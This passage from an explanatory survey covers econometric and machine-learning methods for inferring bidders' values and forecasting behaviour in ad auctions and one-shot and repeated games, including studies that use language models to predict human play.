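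The two studies compared equilibrium with different alternatives. In the first-price auctions, equilibrium did better than a learning model and a risk-neutral quantal response model. In the ad auctions, it did worse than quantal regret, and Nisan and Noti did not test quantal response there. An analyst could not apply either regret method directly to the first-price data, because the students' values changed in every auction.

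## Do the inferred utilities help predict what people do next?

Outside the laboratory, an analyst cannot compare an estimated value with the true one, but can check a forecast against what players do next. Search companies need such forecasts because replaying old bids does not show how advertisers would respond to a new auction rule. The companies also test new rules, typically in 1% of auctions or less, but Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019) point out in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* that an advertiser will hardly notice a rule it encounters so rarely.

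To predict a bid, the analyst needs a rule for how the advertiser chooses bids as well as the advertiser's value. If a click is worth $7.50 to an advertiser, the analyst can work out the profit from every possible bid, but not which bid the advertiser will make tomorrow. One advertiser might jump straight to the most profitable bid, while another might move towards it a few cents at a time. Equilibrium and quantal response models include a rule for choosing actions, but the analyst has to add one to the regret methods, because many different sequences of bids have low regret.

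### From a value to a bid

Noti and Syrgkanis use a rule called gradient ascent. The advertiser looks at whether a slightly higher bid would have raised its profit in the last period, and moves its bid in the profitable direction:

$$b_{t+1}=b_t+\eta\,u_t'(b_t;v),\qquad u_t(b;v)=\bigl(v-p_t(b)\bigr)\,x_t(b).$$

Here $b_t$ is the bid in period *t*, $x_t(b)$ is the number of clicks a bid of *b* would have brought, and $p_t(b)$ is the price per click. The slope $u_t'$ is the rate at which profit rises with the bid. The step size *η* sets how strongly the advertiser reacts to this slope.

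In a made-up example, a bid of *b* dollars in the last hour would have brought 36*b*/(1 + *b*) clicks at a price of *b*/2 each. The advertiser bid $2 and got 24 clicks at $1. Near that bid, each extra dollar brings clicks at a rate of 4 and raises the price of every click by 50 cents. If a click is worth $7.50, the advertiser makes $6.50 on each one, so the slope is

$$4\times6.50-24\times0.50=14.$$

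With a step size of 0.01, the forecast for the next hour is 2 + 0.01 × 14, or $2.14. The most profitable bid in the last hour would have been $3, so an advertiser who best responded to that hour would bid $3 immediately.

Noti and Syrgkanis first estimate the advertiser's value by quantal regret, then estimate the step size by regressing the advertiser's actual bid changes on the slopes. If the advertiser raised its bid by 14 cents when the slope was 14 and cut it by 5 cents when the slope was −5, the step size is 0.01.

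Gradient ascent keeps regret low if the profit curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases as the bid rises. Real click and price curves are uneven, so Noti and Syrgkanis fitted smooth formulas to them that guarantee a concave profit curve.

### Forecasting bids on Bing

Their data cover 13 heavily used keywords on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, over two weeks. They averaged the bids of several thousand advertisers by the hour. Microsoft's software calculated what each advertiser would have got from 12 bids, ranging from 0.1 to 5 times its actual bid.

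In the first test, they fitted each method to the first 90% of an advertiser's record and forecast the rest, which averaged about 20 hours. In the second, they fitted the methods to bids made at night and forecast those made during the day. For this they selected 762 days on which an advertiser's daytime bids were significantly higher than its night bids. In both tests, they forecast the whole period without using any of the bids made in it.

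The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual bid, excluding outliers. The first four methods are statistical and machine-learning models that forecast from past bids. The other three combine the estimated value with the click and price curves.

| Method | Similar conditions | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Linear regression | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook | 11.4% | 19.1% |
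| Neural network | 11.7% | 22.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response to all past hours | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

When conditions stayed similar, an advertiser's past bids predicted its later bids well, and gradient ascent was slightly less accurate than the best of the four methods that used only past bids. When conditions changed, gradient ascent was significantly more accurate than all four.

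In the example, data on clicks and prices can improve the forecast. A method given only the night bids, which are around $2, will forecast a bid close to $2. Suppose competition changes in the morning, so that raising the bid brings 6 extra clicks per dollar instead of 4, while a bid of $2 still brings 24 clicks at $1 each. The slope rises to 6 × 6.50 − 12 = 27, and gradient ascent forecasts $2.27, although the advertiser has never bid that much before.

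However, the three economic methods had more information than the others. They had no access to the advertiser's own daytime bids, but they did have the click and price curves up to the hour before each forecast, which reflect how rivals were bidding that day. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network similar information, but no estimate of the advertiser's value, it went from the least accurate machine-learning method in the night-to-day test to the most accurate, with an error only slightly above that of gradient ascent. Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from the click and price data, and only a little from the inferred value.

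A company considering a new auction rule would not have those data. The change in this test was also a daily cycle that advertisers had been through many times.

The methods' errors differed less when they were given each actual bid before forecasting the next one. In similar conditions, gradient ascent, linear regression and the neural network all had an average error of 8.0%. In the night-to-day test, the error was 8.6% for gradient ascent and 9.2% for the neural network, but the difference was not significant. Predicting that the last bid would be repeated might also have done well, but Noti and Syrgkanis did not include that forecast in the comparison.

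### Good forecasts from wrong values

All three economic methods used the same estimated values, but in similar conditions the error was 12.0% with gradient ascent and 27.4% with best response to the last hour. A forecast's accuracy can therefore depend more on the rule for adjusting bids than on the estimated values.

The comparison also put best response at a disadvantage, because an analyst who assumed it would have inferred different values. Suppose the advertiser in the example keeps bidding $2 while the curves stay the same. If it is best responding, a click must be worth $4, the value at which the slope is zero. With that value, best response correctly forecasts another bid of $2, but with a value of $7.50 it forecasts $3. The 27.4% error is evidence against combining best response with quantal regret values, but it doesn't show how well a method that assumed equilibrium for both inference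 and forecasting would have done.

A wrong value can also produce a good forecast if the step size makes up for it. With a value of $5.75, the slope at $2 is 4 × 4.75 − 12 = 7, and doubling the step size to 0.02 gives the same forecast as before, $2.14. After the morning change, the two versions forecast $2.33 and $2.27. A change in conditions can therefore help distinguish between values, but here a $1.75 difference in the value per click changes the forecast by only 6 cents. That is less than 3% of the bid, while the average error in the night-to-day test was 16.5%.

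Noti and Syrgkanis improved their forecasts by assuming that advertisers also care about visibility. They measured visibility as an advertiser's clicks divided by the most it could get with any bid, which is 24 out of 36, or 67%, in the example. Each advertiser has a target level of visibility and adjusts its bid both to approach that target and to increase profit. In similar conditions, the average error fell from 12.0% to 10.8%, close to the random forest's 10.4%. Forecasts improved for 68% of advertisers, but for 13% the error rose by more than a tenth, mainly because the two extra parameters overfitted their data. Noti and Syrgkanis report results for this version only for similar conditions.

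If advertisers do pay for visibility, a method that counts only clicks probably gets their values wrong, so the improved forecasts are also a reason to doubt the original estimates.

An analyst could forecast bids under new rules without assuming equilibrium by simulating all the advertisers learning at once. In *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023) assume that advertisers use a standard low-regret algorithm and search for the distribution of values that makes the simulated bids match the observed ones. An analyst can then rerun the simulation with those values under different rules, including some whose equilibrium nobody has worked out. Chen and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data from simulated bidders that used the assumed algorithm, then applied it to bids from an e-commerce site. They did not test whether it correctly forecasts how real advertisers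 respond to a new rule.

### Predicting choices without knowing the values

Alaei and colleagues ask how well anyone could predict an advertiser's behavior from its past choices and their costs. In their model, the advertiser repeatedly chooses one of *k* options, such as advertising positions or bids. The costs change from round to round, and everyone sees them before the advertiser chooses. Only the advertiser sees what it gains from an option, and each option's average gain stays the same across rounds. Alaei and colleagues define regret more strictly than Nekipelov and colleagues do, by comparing each choice with the best option at that round's costs instead of with one fixed action.

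Their method keeps track of all the values that fit the advertiser's past choices and predicts the option that is best for the largest share of them. Suppose an advertiser who never makes mistakes decides each day whether to buy an ad. It has bought the ad at 30 cents and turned it down at 70 cents, so the ad must be worth between 30 and 70 cents to it. If today's price is 40 cents, buying is best for three-quarters of the possible values, so the method predicts a purchase. If the advertiser declines, the prediction was wrong, but the range shrinks to between 30 and 40 cents.

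The company can predict well without knowing the exact value. If it knows only that the value is between 30 and 70 cents, it can be sure that the advertiser will buy at 20 cents and decline at 80.

Even perfect knowledge of the values would not always be enough to predict a choice, because the advertiser might find two options equally good. Alaei and colleagues therefore judge predictions by their regret, the amount the advertiser would have lost by following them. If the advertiser's own total regret over *T* rounds is at most *f*(*T*), they prove that the total regret of the predictions is at most of the order of

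$$k^4\,\bigl(f(T)+1\bigr)\log T.$$

If the best option always beats the others by at least *δ*, the number of wrong predictions is also limited to roughly the expression above divided by *δ*.

These guarantees are too loose to be of much use for a short record, since *k*⁴ is 10,000 with only ten options. They also don't rule out mistakes about options that the advertiser has never had a realistic chance to choose. Alaei and colleagues construct a case in which two such options become affordable for the first time in each round. The analyst can only guess between them, and the regret of the predictions reaches *k*/4 even though the advertiser makes no mistakes. A search company could face the same problem when it introduces a new auction rule.

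### Predicting how people play a game once

When people play a game only once, there is no earlier play to extrapolate from. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared several models using 13,863 choices from ten sets of experiments, covering 142 two-player games. The payoffs were known, so the study tested rules of behaviour, not inferred utilities. Wright and Leyton-Brown repeatedly fitted each model to about nine-tenths of the games and used it to predict choices in the rest.

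The models draw on quantal response and on the idea that people reason only a few steps about each other. In a level-k model, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players best respond to level 0, and level-2 players best respond to level 1. In a cognitive hierarchy model, each player best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

On the combined data, level-k and cognitive hierarchy predicted better than QRE, though QRE did better on several of the individual datasets. Models that combined limited reasoning with quantal response did best. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend quantal cognitive hierarchy, which has only two parameters, the precision and the average number of steps of reasoning. The test choices were about 10¹¹⁰ times as likely under this model as under random guessing, compared with about 10⁹⁰ times for ordinary cognitive hierarchy. These ratios are so large because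 they multiply over the roughly 1,400 choices in each test set. Per choice, quantal cognitive hierarchy gave people's actual choices about 20% more probability than random guessing did, and ordinary cognitive hierarchy gave them about 16% more. A version with seven parameters did slightly better on average, but its accuracy varied more.

Nash equilibrium did much worse. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody took, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add random choices to the model. The model fitted best when well over half of the choices were random.

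The fitted models also treated about a third of players as level 0. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown examine what these players might do instead of choosing at random, because their behaviour also affects the predictions for everyone who responds to them.

A model that predicts well how people first play a game may still be poor for inferring utilities from a long record. In the small game, a level-1 row player would expect the column player to go Left half the time. Under that assumption and a precision of 1.05, going Up in 11% of rounds implies an *x* of 15.0. If the analyst instead uses the observed frequency of Left, 68%, the estimate is 10.8, closer to the true value of 10. These players had 200 rounds to learn how often their opponents went Left, so the observed frequency was a better guide to what they expected.

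### Does a behavioural model still help a neural network?

With enough data, a neural network can learn to predict choices directly from the payoffs. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 computer-generated two-by-two games. Participants never played the same game twice and got no feedback between games. The researchers scored models on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the choices gets 100%.

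| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| QRE | 76.5% |
| Level-1 quantal response with risk aversion | 82% |
| Behavioural model with parameters set by neural networks | 97% |

The QRE figure comes from the 2024 preprint of the study. In the last model, people still respond quantally to what they expect their opponents to do, but neural networks adjust the precision and the depth of reasoning for each game. On 500 new games, this model explained 91% of the variation in how often people chose each action, compared with 81% for the best model that kept the same parameters across games.

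People responded less precisely to payoffs in more complicated games, which is another reason not to apply an estimate of precision from one setting to another.

Adding behavioural theory let the researchers interpret the result, but it did not make the predictions more accurate than those of the unrestricted network. D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with *ElementaryNet*, a network designed so that it cannot both form expectations about an opponent and respond to them. On its own, it predicted much less accurately than GameNet, the leading network for one-shot games. When they added explicit levels of players who respond quantally to the levels below, the two networks did equally well. The added levels supplied something that GameNet, the more flexible network, could learn from the data.

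Theory may help more when the new situation differs from those in the data. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), which studies individual decisions rather than games, reports that a machine-learning model built on a behavioural theory predicted choices in new experimental settings better than direct extrapolation from earlier data did.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tested a similar idea in games with the language model GPT-4o. They instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason at different levels, as in a level-k model, and chose the mixture of instructions that best reproduced fewer than 200 human choices from one game. They then generated 883,320 new games and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500. On average, the instructed copies gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o did without instructions,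 1.48 times the probability that a cognitive hierarchy model did and 1.38 times the probability that Nash equilibrium did. In earlier tests, instructions with no basis in theory, such as personality types, sometimes matched the choices in one game but failed in others.

Predicting repeated play may call for a different kind of model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of language models. One model in each pair was trained only to predict text, while the other was also trained to give responses that people approve of. The models trained only to predict text were better at predicting 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games with several rounds, winning 213 of 235 comparisons.

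In one-shot games, the models with further training predicted play better than those without it about four times as often as they predicted it worse. Their predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium, which predicted one-shot play fairly well (correlation 0.62). They were also better at predicting the first round of the longer games, but lost this advantage as the players built a history. Shapira and colleagues attribute the change to reciprocity and retaliation, which an analyst would miss by treating each round as a separate game with the same payoffs.
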